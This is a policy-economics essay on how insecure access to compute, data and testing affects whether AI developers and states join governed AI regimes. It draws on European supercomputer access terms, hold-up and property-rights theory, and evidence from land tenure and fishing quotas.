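# Uncertain access to compute and training data, and its effect on joining governed AI development regimes

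## What governed AI regimes offer, and what a right of access contains

Frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, come from a small number of companies, most of them in the United States and China. In a governed regime, AI developers or their governments accept obligations, such as submitting models to safety tests or reporting large training runs. Governments and researchers have proposed many such regimes and set up a few. Meeting these obligations takes time and money, and a developer that can avoid them has little reason to volunteer, so many of the proposals offer something in return, often access to the computing power (compute), training data, or testing facilities that AI development needs.

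Such an offer is worth less if participants can't rely on it. A new government might rewrite the terms, or an exporting state might stop the supply of chips. Access security is the likelihood that a participant keeps the promised access, on the promised terms, for as long as it complies. So far, people have relied on arguments and analogies rather than measurements to judge whether low access security keeps companies and states out of governed regimes, or makes them invest less once they are in.

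The need for compute is the easiest to quantify. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), gives estimates of $78 million for the compute that trained OpenAI's GPT-4 and $191 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models, and cites a projection of up to $1 billion for a single training run by 2027. Running a model after training takes more compute still. Single companies dominate several points in the chip supply chain, as ASML does in lithography machines. Some of the largest known training sets contain more than 15 trillion tokens (fragments of words), the equivalent of about 128 million books, according to the same report. Tests matter because a developer has to know what its model can do before releasing it, and regulators have grounds to trust an outside tester's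 findings over the developer's own.

Dennis and colleagues point out that a large body of training data is of little use without the compute to train on it. A firm promise of one input can therefore lose most of its value if another is in doubt.

### Four forms of the exchange

The most developed form is the pooled public computing facility, where governments pay for the machines and allocate time on them. Most such schemes serve academic researchers first, according to *Computing Commons* (Davies and Vipra, 2025), a study for the Ada Lovelace Institute based on desk research, two expert roundtables and interviews with more than 20 policymakers and experts. In Europe the main provider is the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), through which the EU and participating states acquire supercomputers. Its "AI Factories" combine supercomputers with support services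 for AI developers. According to EuroHPC JU's *FAQs* on the AI Factories, users pay nothing, but in return they generally acknowledge the facility in their publications, contribute to dissemination events and file a final report.

The Leibniz Supercomputing Centre (LRZ) near Munich requires somewhat more than those light duties. Under its *1.2 Usage Policies*, users of its AI systems must comply with the EU's AI Act and with export controls, and must report on their work if the centre requests it. Davies and Vipra recommend that governments explore attaching conditions to user access, which suggests that governments have done little of this so far. The sums involved are growing, though. According to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost*, EuroHPC JU and member states plan to buy access time (a quantity of computing capacity for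 a stated period) from up to seven much larger "gigafactories".

A joint international project goes further, because members would build frontier models together. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes that the United States and its allies carry out frontier training runs in a shared public-private megaproject. Other versions have names such as "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, describes several joint laboratories among the benefits that might attract signatories. A member can use machines and models that it could not afford alone, but gives up some freedom to build its own.

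In the third form, an exporter supplies advanced chips only to buyers that accept conditions, as in the Secure Chips Agreement, which Belfield models on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The buyer or its government takes on the obligations, and the buyer gets the chips themselves rather than time on someone else's machine.

In a testing programme, a developer gives an evaluator access to its model and may get back results, methods or advice that help it satisfy a regulator. Governments can also exchange this kind of information with one another. Dennis and colleagues mention that the UK's AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute) was developing channels for sharing information about model evaluations with national and international partners.

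The four forms are at different stages of development. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of technical controls, places the international proposals at the conceptual or early negotiation stage and finds that they depend on tools that do not yet work well enough for governance, such as meters built into chips. The public computing centres are the best source for the actual wording of an access right.

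### The parts of an access right

An access right is an entitlement to use compute, data or a testing facility on stated terms. It has eight parts, and a provider can make a firm commitment on some of them and none on others. EuroHPC JU's *Fast Lane Access to AI factories*, a scheme for startups and small companies, is a convenient example.

- Quantity. The Fast Lane grants up to 50,000 GPU hours (a GPU is the usual kind of AI chip). Spread over the longest permitted period of three months, that comes to about 23 chips running day and night. A small company can adapt an existing model with that. It cannot train a frontier one.
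- Duration. Fast Lane allocations last one, two or three months. In its separate call for science and collaborative EU projects, EuroHPC JU grants six.
- Priority in the queue. Fast Lane applications go first in, first out, with approval within four working days. Scientific applicants go through expert review and may wait up to a month after the cut-off date. EuroHPC JU (2026) describes access modes designed to put startups, scale-ups and small firms ahead. That is a policy choice, and a later policy could reverse it.
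- Price. EuroHPC JU charges nothing for time under its access calls. A zero price for one allocation is no promise about the price of the next.
- Permitted use. A provider may exclude certain kinds of work, or demand to see what the user is doing. Dennis and colleagues discuss shared compute with monitoring mechanisms attached, and warn that such conditions could stop recipients from using it for their own goals.
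- Transferability. Can the holder sell the time, lend it, or take it to another machine? A Fast Lane user can request resources on a single system only. The user terms of CINECA (2024), an Italian supercomputing centre, define the user as the individual who has authorisation, so a company's access may hang on named employees.
- Grounds for revocation, meaning withdrawal of access by whoever granted it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests that an international body could revoke compute licences, or trigger chips to deactivate themselves, when an actor breaks agreed limits. A participant would want to know who decides that a breach has occurred, and on what evidence.
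- Remedy if the provider breaks the promise. CINECA may make "any reasonable change" to its access policy at any time, and a user who does not accept the change may stop using the machines. The user can leave, but that clause offers no compensation for work already built around the old terms.

Elinor Ostrom, the political scientist who studied how communities manage shared fisheries, forests and irrigation systems, drew up a similar list. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) applies her principles to AI. In long-lived institutions, rules on how much a member may take, and when, match the rules on what each member must contribute. Sanctions rise with the seriousness of the offence, and members have quick, cheap ways to settle disputes. Compared with that list, the European terms are detailed on quantity and time, but CINECA's clause on changes offers little of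 the protection a user would need. Garrido-Merchán rightly calls the idea that AI resources behave like Ostrom's commons a "wager", since she studied long-standing communities, while an AI developer may deal with a provider for three months.

A prospective participant can be unsure of an access right in three ways. It may not know whether it will get access, for instance because reviewers have yet to score its application. It may have access but not know what the terms mean, such as what counts as a "reasonable" change or as compliance with a safety standard that regulators are still writing. Or it may understand the terms but doubt that access will last.

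Uncertainty about whether access will be granted does limited damage, because a rejected applicant has usually spent little beyond the application. Uncertainty about how long access will last does more, because by the time access ends, a company may have written software for one type of chip or hired staff near one facility. This spending is a sunk investment, which the company cannot recover if it loses access or leaves. The provider can then worsen the terms, knowing that it would be expensive for the company to go elsewhere. Economists call this hold-up. Unclear terms make it easier, because a provider can present a worse deal as the correct reading of the old one.

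### Benefit sharing and the case for conditional access

Dennis and colleagues give the fullest account of the exchange between states. They define international AI benefit sharing as deliberate efforts to bring AI's economic or social gains to more countries, and sooner. They divide what can be shared into development resources (compute, data, technical talent and knowledge of training methods), the use of finished AI systems, and money. Some advocates want sharing to speed up growth in poorer countries, while others want it to make those countries less dependent on foreign technology. A third motive is geopolitical, and it includes the argument for conditional access.

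Some harms from advanced AI would cross borders, so states may all gain if everyone keeps to common safety standards. But each state is tempted to leave compliance to the others, and a state with a young AI industry may fear that the standards will hold that industry back. If access to compute or models depends on taking part, states have a stronger reason to join. The report points to "Grand Bargain" agreements in other fields and to a proposal for an AI version of Atoms for Peace, the American programme that promoted civilian nuclear technology. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes the same approach in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, where states without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them in exchange for peaceful nuclear technology and a commitment to pursue disarmament.

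Sharing might also reduce racing between states. If the commitments are "credible", as Dennis and colleagues put it, a state promised future benefits could gain more by cutting its own AI spending than by gambling on coming first. But they also cite modelling in which sharing technology can bring a lagging state close enough to the leader that it joins a race it would otherwise have stayed out of.

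The report is least optimistic about the credibility of promises to share benefits. A frontier state could renege, leaving a recipient that had planned around the benefits more vulnerable than before. The report predicts that potential recipients will be sceptical and cites foreign aid as evidence. In 2023, only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the UN's aid target of 0.7% of national income. International promises also lack the courts that enforce domestic contracts. A provider could even restrict trade in a technology that would have spread anyway, then offer states relief from those restrictions as a benefit of signing. Or it could wait until a recipient depends on its systems, then threaten to revoke access. In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, their short summary of the work, Clare, Manning and Dennis add that states with geopolitical aims may consider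 this sort of influence an advantage.

The full report sees an advantage in cloud computing because a provider can grant, adjust or withdraw access as needed. This flexibility makes a conditional bargain enforceable, but it also gives the recipient reason to worry about losing access. A workable regime has to make withdrawal easy after a breach and hard at any other time. Dennis and colleagues therefore call for credible assurance mechanisms, but they do not design one.

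Their argument is policy reasoning, and the aid record shows that rich states miss targets but not that recipients decline offers for that reason. It mostly concerns recipients in low- and middle-income countries. A leading AI company has a much better outside option (what it can get without joining), because it can build a data centre or rent from a commercial cloud. Even for poorer countries, the market supplies part of what a regime might offer. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (2026) observes that markets have already spread some consumer versions of AI widely, although being able to use a chatbot does not give a country the compute to train one.

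### Three claims to test

The worry about uncertain access bundles together three claims:

1. Insecure access reduces investment.
2. Insecure access reduces participation, meaning joining a regime and staying in it.
3. Making access secure would raise participation.

A startup can join a governed regime while investing almost nothing. It may happily accept free Fast Lane hours on weak terms, because a three-month allocation requires little of its own money. Even strong evidence that people invest less when their rights are insecure therefore does not show whether they would refuse to join.

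The claim about making access secure is harder to establish than the other two because it predicts the effect of a policy change. A developer might distrust the access on offer but have a bigger reason to stay out, such as burdensome obligations or a good outside option, and then better guarantees would not bring it in. A regime can also gain members by asking less of them. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026) contrasts instruments such as the OECD's AI principles, which tie AI governance to human rights and democracy, with the China-backed WAICO, which seeks the widest coalition it can around access and development and accepts thin norms in exchange. If many states join WAICO, it will be impossible to tell from the membership list alone whether they joined for the promised access or because the duties were light.

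No published study appears to have tested any of the three claims on frontier AI. The closest formal work is *Compliance Moral Hazard and the Backfiring Mandate* (2026), which models institutions deciding whether to join a federated learning scheme. Members of such a scheme train a shared model without pooling their raw data. Each institution weighs better detection against the costs of compliance and of leaking information. Each new member benefits the others, but by less as the group grows, and in some conditions the coalition unravels. The work is theoretical and concerns a different kind of institution, and the uncertainty in its model is about what sort of institutions the other members are.

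Counts of who has joined existing agreements also don't show whether access terms affect the decision to join. Dennis and colleagues cite a UN finding that 118 countries were party to none of seven major AI governance initiatives outside the UN. They read this as a sign of how few countries are included in AI governance, and a country that was never offered membership has not turned it down. A direct test would need a regime whose access terms differ between participants or change over time, and a record of which developers joined, declined or left.

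## How uncertain access enters a firm's decision to join

No regime has yet produced such a record. Without one, we can still work out how much insecure access should matter to a firm that weighs costs against benefits. This depends heavily on how much the firm has to spend before it gets anything back.

### The value of joining

Suppose a developer has to make a sunk investment of K to join a governed regime. Each year the access is worth b, and complying with the rules costs c. The firm keeps its access from one year to the next with probability s. If it loses access it leaves, so b and c both stop. With a discount rate r (at 10%, a payment of 110 next year is worth 100 today) and a horizon of T years, the value of joining is:

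V = −K + Σ (b − c) × (s / (1 + r))^t, summed over the years t = 1 to T

The firm joins if V is at least as large as the value of its outside option.

This example uses K = 100, b = 60, c = 25, r = 10% and T = 5, with an outside option worth zero. The numbers are made up to show how these quantities interact and are not estimates of what any real regime is worth.

| Yearly chance of keeping access (s) | Chance of keeping it all five years | Value of joining if K = 100 | Value of joining if K = 20 |
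|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | +32.7 | +112.7 |
| 95% | 77% | +15.2 | +95.2 |
| 90% | 59% | about 0 | +79.8 |
| 80% | 33% | −25.7 | +54.3 |

At K = 100, a 90% chance of keeping access each year is low enough to eliminate the entire gain from joining. This has the same effect as raising the discount rate from 10% to about 22%.

If the sunk investment K is only 20, the firm gains 54.3 by joining, even with a one-in-five chance of losing access each year. Joining remains worthwhile as long as the yearly chance of keeping access is above about 40%. Insecure access therefore deters firms mainly when the sunk investment is large. K includes only what the firm can't recover, so a firm that spends 100 on standard servers and can resell them for 80 is close to the K = 20 case.

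The formula assumes the firm can drop its obligations when it loses access, which isn't always true. If the regime's rules are also law, the firm incurs c for all five years, whatever happens to b. At a 90% yearly chance of keeping access, this lowers the value of joining from about zero to −23.8.

The length of promised access also matters. If the regime offers three years instead of five, a firm that joins at K = 100 loses 13.0 even if its access is perfectly secure. Firms may therefore avoid a three-year programme because the term is too short to repay the cost of entry, though an administrator might blame fear of revocation.

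The s in the formula is the firm's own estimate, and it may be more pessimistic than the provider's record justifies. The formula also treats a loss of 100 as exactly ten times as bad as a loss of 10, which is reasonable for a large company but much less so for a startup that the larger loss would bankrupt.

Firms usually have some choice over K, too. Suppose this firm can choose a light version of joining, spending 20 on software that would run anywhere and netting 12 a year instead of 35. If access is perfectly secure, the full version is worth more, 32.7 against 25.5. If the yearly chance of keeping access is 95%, the light version is worth more, 19.5 against 15.2, and at 80% it is still worth 5.5. The firm therefore joins at every level of security in the table, so the effect of uncertain access would not show up in a count of members. But the firm cuts its investment by four-fifths when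 the chance drops from 100% to 95%.

### Worse terms after the money is spent

So far the firm has either kept its access on the original terms or lost it. The firm also risks hold-up, which *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) explains with a printing press. The owner leases the press to a publisher for $5,500 a day and just breaks even, because operating it costs $1,500 and the fixed costs are $4,000. A second publisher would pay at most $3,500, and moving the press elsewhere would bring in only $1,000 a day.

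Once the press is in place, the first publisher can find an excuse to push the price down almost to $3,500. The owner then loses money on the investment as a whole, but still does better by printing than by stopping. The $2,000 difference is the "appropriable" part of the owner's earnings, the part the publisher can take without losing the use of the press. Without the second publisher, the owner would have $3,000 at risk.

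The same thing can happen to the developer in the worked example. Suppose its specialised software and staff would earn only 10 a year elsewhere. After two years the provider adds new reporting duties and moves the developer down the queue, until membership nets it barely more than 10 a year. The developer stays because leaving would be no better. Over the five years it loses 18.7 by joining, but it never loses access, so a count of revocations would make the regime look perfectly reliable.

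Even a clear, enforceable contract offers a firm limited protection, because delay during a lawsuit can be a powerful threat, as Klein and colleagues point out. They observe that newspapers generally own their presses while book publishers generally don't, and suggest that this may be because books can be printed later and by a press anywhere in the country. A developer with a release date to meet is probably more like a newspaper, since it is also vulnerable to delay.

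Hold-up can also run in the other direction. The press owner could threaten a publisher who can't quickly find another press, and a frontier laboratory could demand looser obligations once a government has spent public money on a facility designed around its participation.

Williamson (1979) argued in *Transaction-Cost Economics* that competition at the start is a poor safeguard. A buyer may have many suppliers to choose from when it awards a contract, but after one supplier has invested in special equipment or skills, the two sides depend on each other and the other bidders offer little competition. Standard goods pose few such hazards, because either side can easily trade with someone else.

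Skills can make an arrangement as hard for a firm to leave as machines can. Williamson cites the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who watched a Hungarian factory fail for a year to make a single flawless light bulb on an imported machine, while an identical machine worked well in Germany. An AI team that has spent a year learning the quirks of one supercomputer may likewise be unable to use some of that knowledge elsewhere.

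According to the same article, some contracts are made only if both parties trust the process for settling disputes. Williamson's (2009) Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics*, describes three responses to a lack of credible commitments. Some companies replace specialised investments with generic ones, as in the lighter way of joining described above. Others bring the work in-house, which for an AI developer would mean building its own data centre. In other cases, the deal never happens. A company that makes generic investments still joins, so only the other two responses reduce participation.

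Williamson reports that researchers had run more than 800 empirical tests of this theory by 2006, and that the results broadly supported it. He is the theory's chief architect, though he cites reviews by others. The theory's core prediction is about when a company buys from outside and when it produces for itself, so the tests are good evidence that businesses take hold-up seriously. They don't show how many developers would turn down a governed regime for fear of hold-up.

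### Who decides when the contract has a gap

No contract can cover everything that might happen to a computing facility over five years. Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, argue that the owner of an asset decides whatever the contract leaves out, a power they call residual rights of control. For example, if a publisher has contracted for one print run and then wants another, the owner of the press can refuse.

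In their model, two managers first make investments that no contract can specify, then bargain over what to do once circumstances are clear. Bargaining costs nothing and both sides have the same information, so they always reach the efficient outcome, and the extra print run goes ahead if it is worthwhile. However, ownership affects how they split the gain, and each manager knows this when deciding how much to invest. Suppose a developer could spend 60 writing software that would make a shared machine worth 100 more to it, but expects to give up half of that gain when it renegotiates its access. It would keep only 50, which is less than the 60 it would spend, so it doesn't write the software, and the two sides together miss out on a net gain of 40.

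In this model, no one leaves after investing. All the harm comes from investments that managers decide not to make. The model therefore gives much stronger support to the claim that insecure access reduces investment than to the claim that it reduces participation.

Current terms of access often explicitly leave residual control with the provider. CINECA, for example, reserves the right to make any reasonable change to its access policy. Moving control to users would have a drawback. Grossman and Hart stress that when one party gains residual rights, the other loses them, which distorts the loser's incentives. A computing centre that could never reassign its machines would have less reason to improve them.

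In *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (1990), Hart and John Moore extended the argument to employees, who depend on assets they don't own. A firm's owner can dismiss workers one at a time, while an outside customer can only stop dealing with the firm as a whole. A regime that can exclude one developer and keep the rest has a similar selective power, and each member has more to fear from it than from a provider that can only cut off access by closing the facility to everyone.

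Economists disagree about how far to trust these models. In *The Firm as a Subeconomy*, Holmström (1998) objects that the Hart–Moore model, taken literally, can explain why individuals own assets but not why firms do. This is a problem here because both the developers and the computing centres are organisations.

In *Moral Hazard and the Property Rights Approach to the Theory of the Firm*, Schmitz adds to the property rights model the possibility that people shirk after the investment in ways the other side can't observe. The investing party then sometimes has a stronger incentive to invest if the other party owns the asset. So theory doesn't guarantee that giving developers more control over a shared facility will encourage them to invest in it, though it may usually do so.

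### The value of waiting

A firm that doubts its access can also put off the decision. For example, suppose a parliament will vote in a year on whether to keep a regime. A developer can join now for 100 or wait for the vote. The regime has a 70% chance of surviving, in which case access from then on will be worth 160. If parliament ends the regime, access will be worth nothing. Joining now also brings a net benefit of 20 in the first year. The discount rate is again 10%.

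- Joining now costs 100 and brings 20 for certain plus a 70% chance of 160, all a year from now. The value today is (20 + 0.7 × 160) / 1.1 − 100 = +20.0.
- Waiting means that the developer pays the 100 only if the vote goes well. The value today is 0.7 × (160 − 100) / 1.1 = +38.2.

Joining now is profitable, but waiting is better. By waiting, the developer avoids a 30% chance of wasting 100 and saves a year's interest on the money, which together are worth 40 at the end of the year. It gives up only the 20 it would have earned in the meantime. If the entry cost is 20, joining now is better, because it is worth 100.0 and waiting is worth 89.1.

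*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980) states the general rule that a firm should make an irreversible investment only when the cost of delay exceeds the expected value of the information gained by waiting. *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1982) derives a formula for the value of the option to wait when costs and benefits both fluctuate over time. Under ordinary assumptions, it can be best to wait until the benefits are about twice the cost. The standard reference today is a 1994 book by Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck. *The Odd Notion of “Reversible Investment”* cites them for the view that the usual test, whether the present value of benefits exceeds that of costs, gives the right timing only for investments a firm can reverse.

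Waiting helps a firm only if it will learn something in the meantime. In the first worked example, the risk of losing access is the same every year, so a firm that waited would face the same decision a year later. That firm either joins at once or stays out for good, while a firm facing a vote may wait and join later. Low membership in a regime's first year could therefore mean that firms have decided against joining or that they are waiting, and a regulator would need to know which before offering stronger guarantees.

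Sometimes the firm can learn whether the provider keeps its promises only by watching how the provider treats its members. If every developer waits for others to join first, nobody learns this. A few early members with little to lose could give the others something to observe, which is an argument for letting developers start with small commitments. However, frontier AI advances so fast that a developer may lose far more from a year's delay than the 20 in the example. Such a developer may join at once despite its doubts, or build its own capacity and not join at all.

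### When insecurity does not keep firms out

Insecure access does little harm to a regime's appeal if the alternative is just as insecure. Suppose the developer could rent from a commercial cloud instead, again for a sunk cost of 100, and net 30 a year rather than the regime's 35. If the cloud is perfectly secure, it is worth 13.7, and the developer prefers it once the yearly risk of losing access to the regime passes about 5%. But if both facilities depend on imported chips and the same export ban would cut off both, the developer prefers the regime to the cloud however likely the ban is, though the risk of a ban might persuade it to use neither.

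Joining can even be the safer choice. Belfield expects states to join his proposed Secure Chips Agreement to keep their access to advanced chips, whether or not they agreed with the regime at first. A state or firm that doubts the promise of access may still sign if refusing would certainly cut off its supply. It may also pay for a backup, much as Klein and colleagues predict that a publisher afraid of hold-up will keep standby facilities it would not otherwise need.

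Some firms join for reasons that have little to do with access. A developer that expects the regime's safety standards to become law may want a say in writing them. In the worked example, at an 80% yearly chance of keeping access, it would join if that influence were worth more than 25.7. Unsettled rules make access less secure but leave more room for influence. Garrido-Merchán distinguishes between members of a jointly training consortium who can help set the training objective and members who can only opt in to one that a coordinator has chosen. Only the first kind of membership would attract a developer seeking influence.

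Insecurity can also increase investment, if spending money strengthens the firm's claim. Farmers sometimes plant trees for this reason on land that others might take from them. A computing centre might similarly favour existing heavy users when it renews allocations. For the earlier developer with K = 20 and an 80% yearly chance of keeping access, joining is worth 54.3. If spending another 15 on visible projects at the centre raised that chance to 90%, joining would be worth 64.8, so the developer would spend the money. With fully secure access, it would have kept the 15 and joining would be worth 112.7. High investment by members therefore does not prove that they feel secure.

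### States, frontier laboratories and small developers

A state's decision has the same general structure as a firm's, but the quantities mean different things. A state's sunk cost, K, includes capacity that it chose not to build. If a government cancels a national computing programme because a treaty promises it time on machines abroad, K includes the lost years, which it cannot recover through resale. States can also be on both sides of the hold-up problem, because a government that fears hold-up by a foreign supplier can itself rewrite its own companies' terms of access.

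Promised compute may hardly affect a leading state's decision to join. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) treats entry into an AI treaty as a choice between cooperating and racing. A state that is well ahead may refuse if it values winning highly enough and thinks a catastrophe unlikely enough. The paper finds that joining can still be worthwhile for a state with an 80% chance of winning, and that a lagging state could offer concessions to persuade the leader to join. These results depend on guesses about the value of winning and the probability of disaster, which are far harder to estimate than the price of a data centre.

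Access matters more to states behind the frontier, and *International Agreements on AI Safety* presents shared AI resources as an incentive mainly for them. Rich states that import chips fall in between. Belfield warns that the United Arab Emirates or Saudi Arabia could chafe at limits on their supply. They can afford alternatives if any exist, so a regime could keep them in only while its members control the advanced chips.

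Companies differ at least as widely, since smaller firms have orders of magnitude less compute than the few organisations at the frontier, as Garrido-Merchán notes. A frontier laboratory that already owns large data centres gains little from more machine time. If access is worth 28 a year to it instead of 60, the net benefit after compliance is 3 a year, or 11.4 over five years in today's money, so it would not pay 12 to join, however secure the access. A regime would have to offer such a laboratory something else, such as influence over the rules or easier regulatory approval, or legally require it to take part.

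Small developers, at the other extreme, can join a scheme like the Fast Lane and avoid building anything that depends on the access lasting, so stronger guarantees would affect their investment more than their decision to join. Access security is most likely to affect whether firms between these extremes join. A company training its own mid-sized models, for instance, may need to build its product around a shared facility to make access worthwhile, but lack the money for its own data centre.

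## Measured effects of insecure rights in land, fisheries and telecoms

The examples in the last section used invented numbers, but economists have measured the effects of insecure access to other resources, mainly farmland, fishing grounds and telephone networks. Most of their studies measure how much people invest or what a right sells for. Few record whether anyone declined to take part, so they mainly provide evidence about whether insecure access reduces investment.

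### Land titles and fallow fields

In *Property Rights and Investment Incentives*, Besley (1995) gives three reasons why stronger land rights might lead farmers to invest more. Farmers expect to keep the land and benefit from improving it, they may be able to borrow against it, and they can sell or rent it to someone who will pay for the improvements. A developer usually can't mortgage or sell its hours on a public supercomputer, so only the first reason, security, applies directly to compute. It therefore matters which of the three explains the measured gains.

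The fullest evidence comes from *The Impact of Land Property Rights Interventions on Investment and Agricultural Productivity* (Lawry, Samii and colleagues, 2014). It reviews 20 quantitative and nine qualitative studies of programmes in poorer countries that gave farmers freehold title or registered the rights they already had. On average, formal recognition raised the value of what the land produced by about 40% and household income or consumption by about 15%, and made long-term investment about five percentage points more likely.

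The effects behind these averages differ greatly between places. For both productivity and investment, the range in which the reviewers would expect 95% of effects to fall includes zero. They found no consistent effect on borrowing, though few studies measured it. Both studies that asked farmers about expropriation found that title made them less afraid of it. So the gains probably come more from security than from credit, which makes them more relevant to compute.

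The productivity gains were much smaller in Africa than in Latin America and Asia. Lawry and colleagues suggest that customary arrangements already gave many African farmers secure land, so a formal title added little. African farmers were also poorer and less able to pay for improvements, and the reviewers couldn't separate the two explanations. Either explanation would limit what guarantees can do for an AI regime, because a stronger promise of access does little for a developer that already trusts its access or has no money to invest.

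The true effects are probably smaller than these averages. Most of the studies compared farmers with and without title, adjusting for differences such as wealth, but didn't explain why only some farmers had received title. If titles went to the farmers with the most to gain, the comparison exaggerates the benefit. A few studies used better comparisons. In Vietnam, for instance, provinces introduced titles at different times, so researchers could compare changes in provinces that had titles with changes in provinces that did not yet have them.

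In qualitative research in Peru, people with registered land said they feared eviction by the government but not by other individuals. A state that issues land titles can also ignore them, and a government that promises time on its own computers can break that promise.

A newer meta-analysis covers more outcomes but is less reliable. Mannepalli, Kemboi and colleagues (2026), in *Is the relationship between agricultural performance and land tenure security uniform across the world?*, selected 35 studies published between 1990 and 2024 and pooled those with comparable figures. On their standardised scale, secure tenure was positively associated with productivity (0.32), overall investment (0.14) and soil and water conservation (0.42). They found no statistically significant association with spending on fertiliser, irrigation or planting. The difference between conservation and fertiliser makes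 sense, because farmers benefit from fertiliser within a season or so but wait years to benefit from terraces and drainage.

The paper by Mannepalli and colleagues supports the general direction of the earlier review but is a poor source for the size of any effect. They did not formally score the quality of the studies, and they merged elasticities, odds ratios and regression coefficients into a single scale. They found signs of publication bias for productivity, meaning that studies with positive results were more likely to be published. Their 95% interval for productivity, 0.14 to 0.42, is not centred on their estimate of 0.32, as such an interval normally would be. They also list a study of tree crops as being from Costa Rica, while Lawry and colleagues list it as being from Nicaragua.

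Farmers sometimes invest to strengthen a weak claim to land, so all these comparisons could show more investment on secure plots even if security had no effect on investment. Besley investigated this problem in two regions of Ghana.

Goldstein and Udry (2008), in *The Profits of Power*, avoided much of this problem by studying fallowing, an investment that puts a farmer's claim at risk. They followed 240 married couples in Akwapim, in southern Ghana, and interviewed husbands and wives separately 15 times over two years. A paramount chief ultimately controls the land there, and extended families allocate it to their members according to need and political influence. Farmers almost never lose a plot while crops are growing on it, but they can lose it while it lies fallow, which the soil needs between crops.

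Soil scientists recommend about six to eight years of fallow in this kind of farming, but the median plot had four. If the risk of losing a fallow plot were 5% a year, a hypothetical figure, a farmer would have an 81% chance of still holding it after four years and a 74% chance after six. Each extra year of fallow improves the soil but increases the chance that someone else will take the land.

About 18% of the people in the sample held a local office, such as head of a lineage or spokesman for a chief, and they left their land fallow for longer. They might have been richer or better farmers, so Goldstein and Udry also compared different plots belonging to the same person. Office holders left land from their own lineage fallow significantly longer than land they obtained in other ways, such as by renting, where their office gave them less protection. Skill and wealth can't explain this difference,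 because they are the same across all of a farmer's plots.

Each extra year of fallow added about 550,000 cedis to profit per hectare, compared with an average profit of about 600,000. This estimate is more than three times what a simple comparison gives, and it assumes that a farmer's social standing affects profits only through the length of the fallow. Wives earned about 900,000 cedis less per hectare than their husbands on similar plots, and the husbands' longer fallows accounted for the entire gap.

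An AI developer might face a similar choice if a computing centre reassigned any hours the developer left idle. The developer would have reason to keep running jobs even when it would do better to stop and rewrite its software. Influence over the people who allocate time could also matter, because a developer with more of it would be more secure than another with an identical contract.

But the Ghanaian numbers don't transfer to compute, because soil recovers when it is left unused and an idle chip only gets older. A farmer who loses a plot also loses all the fertility built up in it, but a developer that loses a machine keeps its staff and can usually move some of its software. Data also differs from land because many developers can train on the same dataset at once. A licensed developer therefore has little to fear from other users, but it needs to know that the owner won't withdraw permission.

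### What buyers pay for fishing quotas

Land studies rarely show how large a risk farmers think they face. Fishing quotas give a better idea of the risk fishers think they face, because people buy and lease them. In many fisheries the government sets a total catch each year and divides it among the holders of individual transferable quotas. Someone with 1% of the quota can land 1% of the catch, lease that right to another fisher for the year, or sell it permanently.

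The lease price reflects one year's expected profit, while the purchase price reflects every year the buyer expects to keep the quota. Economists call the yearly lease price divided by the purchase price the dividend-price ratio, a term borrowed from the stock market. Suppose a quota leases for L a year, profits are steady, the interest rate is r, and the holder has a chance h of losing the quota each year. (In the participation formula of the last section, h would be 1 − s.) The purchase price is then:

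P = Σ L × ((1 − h) / (1 + r))^t = L × (1 + r) / (r + h), summed over all years from t = 0

The ratio L / P is therefore (r + h) / (1 + r), which is about r for a secure quota and roughly r + h for an insecure one. At 5% interest, a quota that leases for 100 a year sells for 2,100 if it is secure, but for only 700 if the holder has a 10% chance of losing it each year. The lease price stays at 100 because someone leasing for this year is not affected by a loss next year.

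Grainger and Costello (2011), in *The Value of Secure Property Rights*, used this ratio to compare quotas in New Zealand, Canada and the United States. New Zealand treats a quota as a permanent right and owes the holder compensation if it ends the programme. Under American law, a quota is a permit that "may be revoked, limited, or modified at any time", without compensation. One red snapper fisher in the Gulf of Mexico told the researchers that "we don't really own anything". Canada also treats quotas as a revocable privilege.

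The study's broadest comparison used about 2,100 yearly observations and controlled for interest rates and type of fish. Other versions also controlled for species biology, collapsed stocks, and changes in catches and prices.

| Comparison | Difference in the dividend-price ratio |
|---|---|
| United States against New Zealand | 5.7 to 13.5 percentage points higher |
| Canada against New Zealand | 1.5 to 7.0 points higher |
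| New Zealand species with extensive illegal fishing, against others there | about 3 points higher |
| New Zealand species that migrate far outside its waters, against others there | 0.8 to 1.1 points higher |
| New Zealand from 1992 onwards, against earlier years | about 4 points lower |

All the differences match the direction the theory predicts, though the result for Canada is not significant in every version. But the American gap seems too large for fear of revocation alone to explain. At 5% interest, a gap of 13.5 points implies an extra 14% chance of losing the quota each year, so a holder would have less than an even chance of keeping it for five years. Yet Alaska's halibut and sablefish quotas began in 1995, and fishers were still leasing them in 2006. Buyers may have been too pessimistic, but American banks were also generally unwilling to accept quotas as collateral, which would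 lower the purchase price. The comparison includes only four American fisheries, although the gap remains significant without the two with the highest ratios.

The differences within New Zealand are more convincing because all its fisheries operate under the same national law. The drop from 1992 is especially relevant to AI regimes because it followed a change in how secure the rights were. The government had issued quotas as fixed tonnages, then found that they allowed too much fishing. From 1989 it bought back the excess instead of cutting quotas without payment. In 1992 it also settled a dispute over Māori fishing rights by allocating Māori 20% of the catch in some key stocks. Grainger and Costello argue that these decisions made holders more confident in their rights. But they only compare the periods before and after, so other changes around 1992 may have contributed.

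Grainger and Costello (2014) conclude in *Capitalizing property rights insecurity in natural resource assets* that asset prices reflect insecurity from ownership disputes, illegal fishing and the chance that rights will be revoked.

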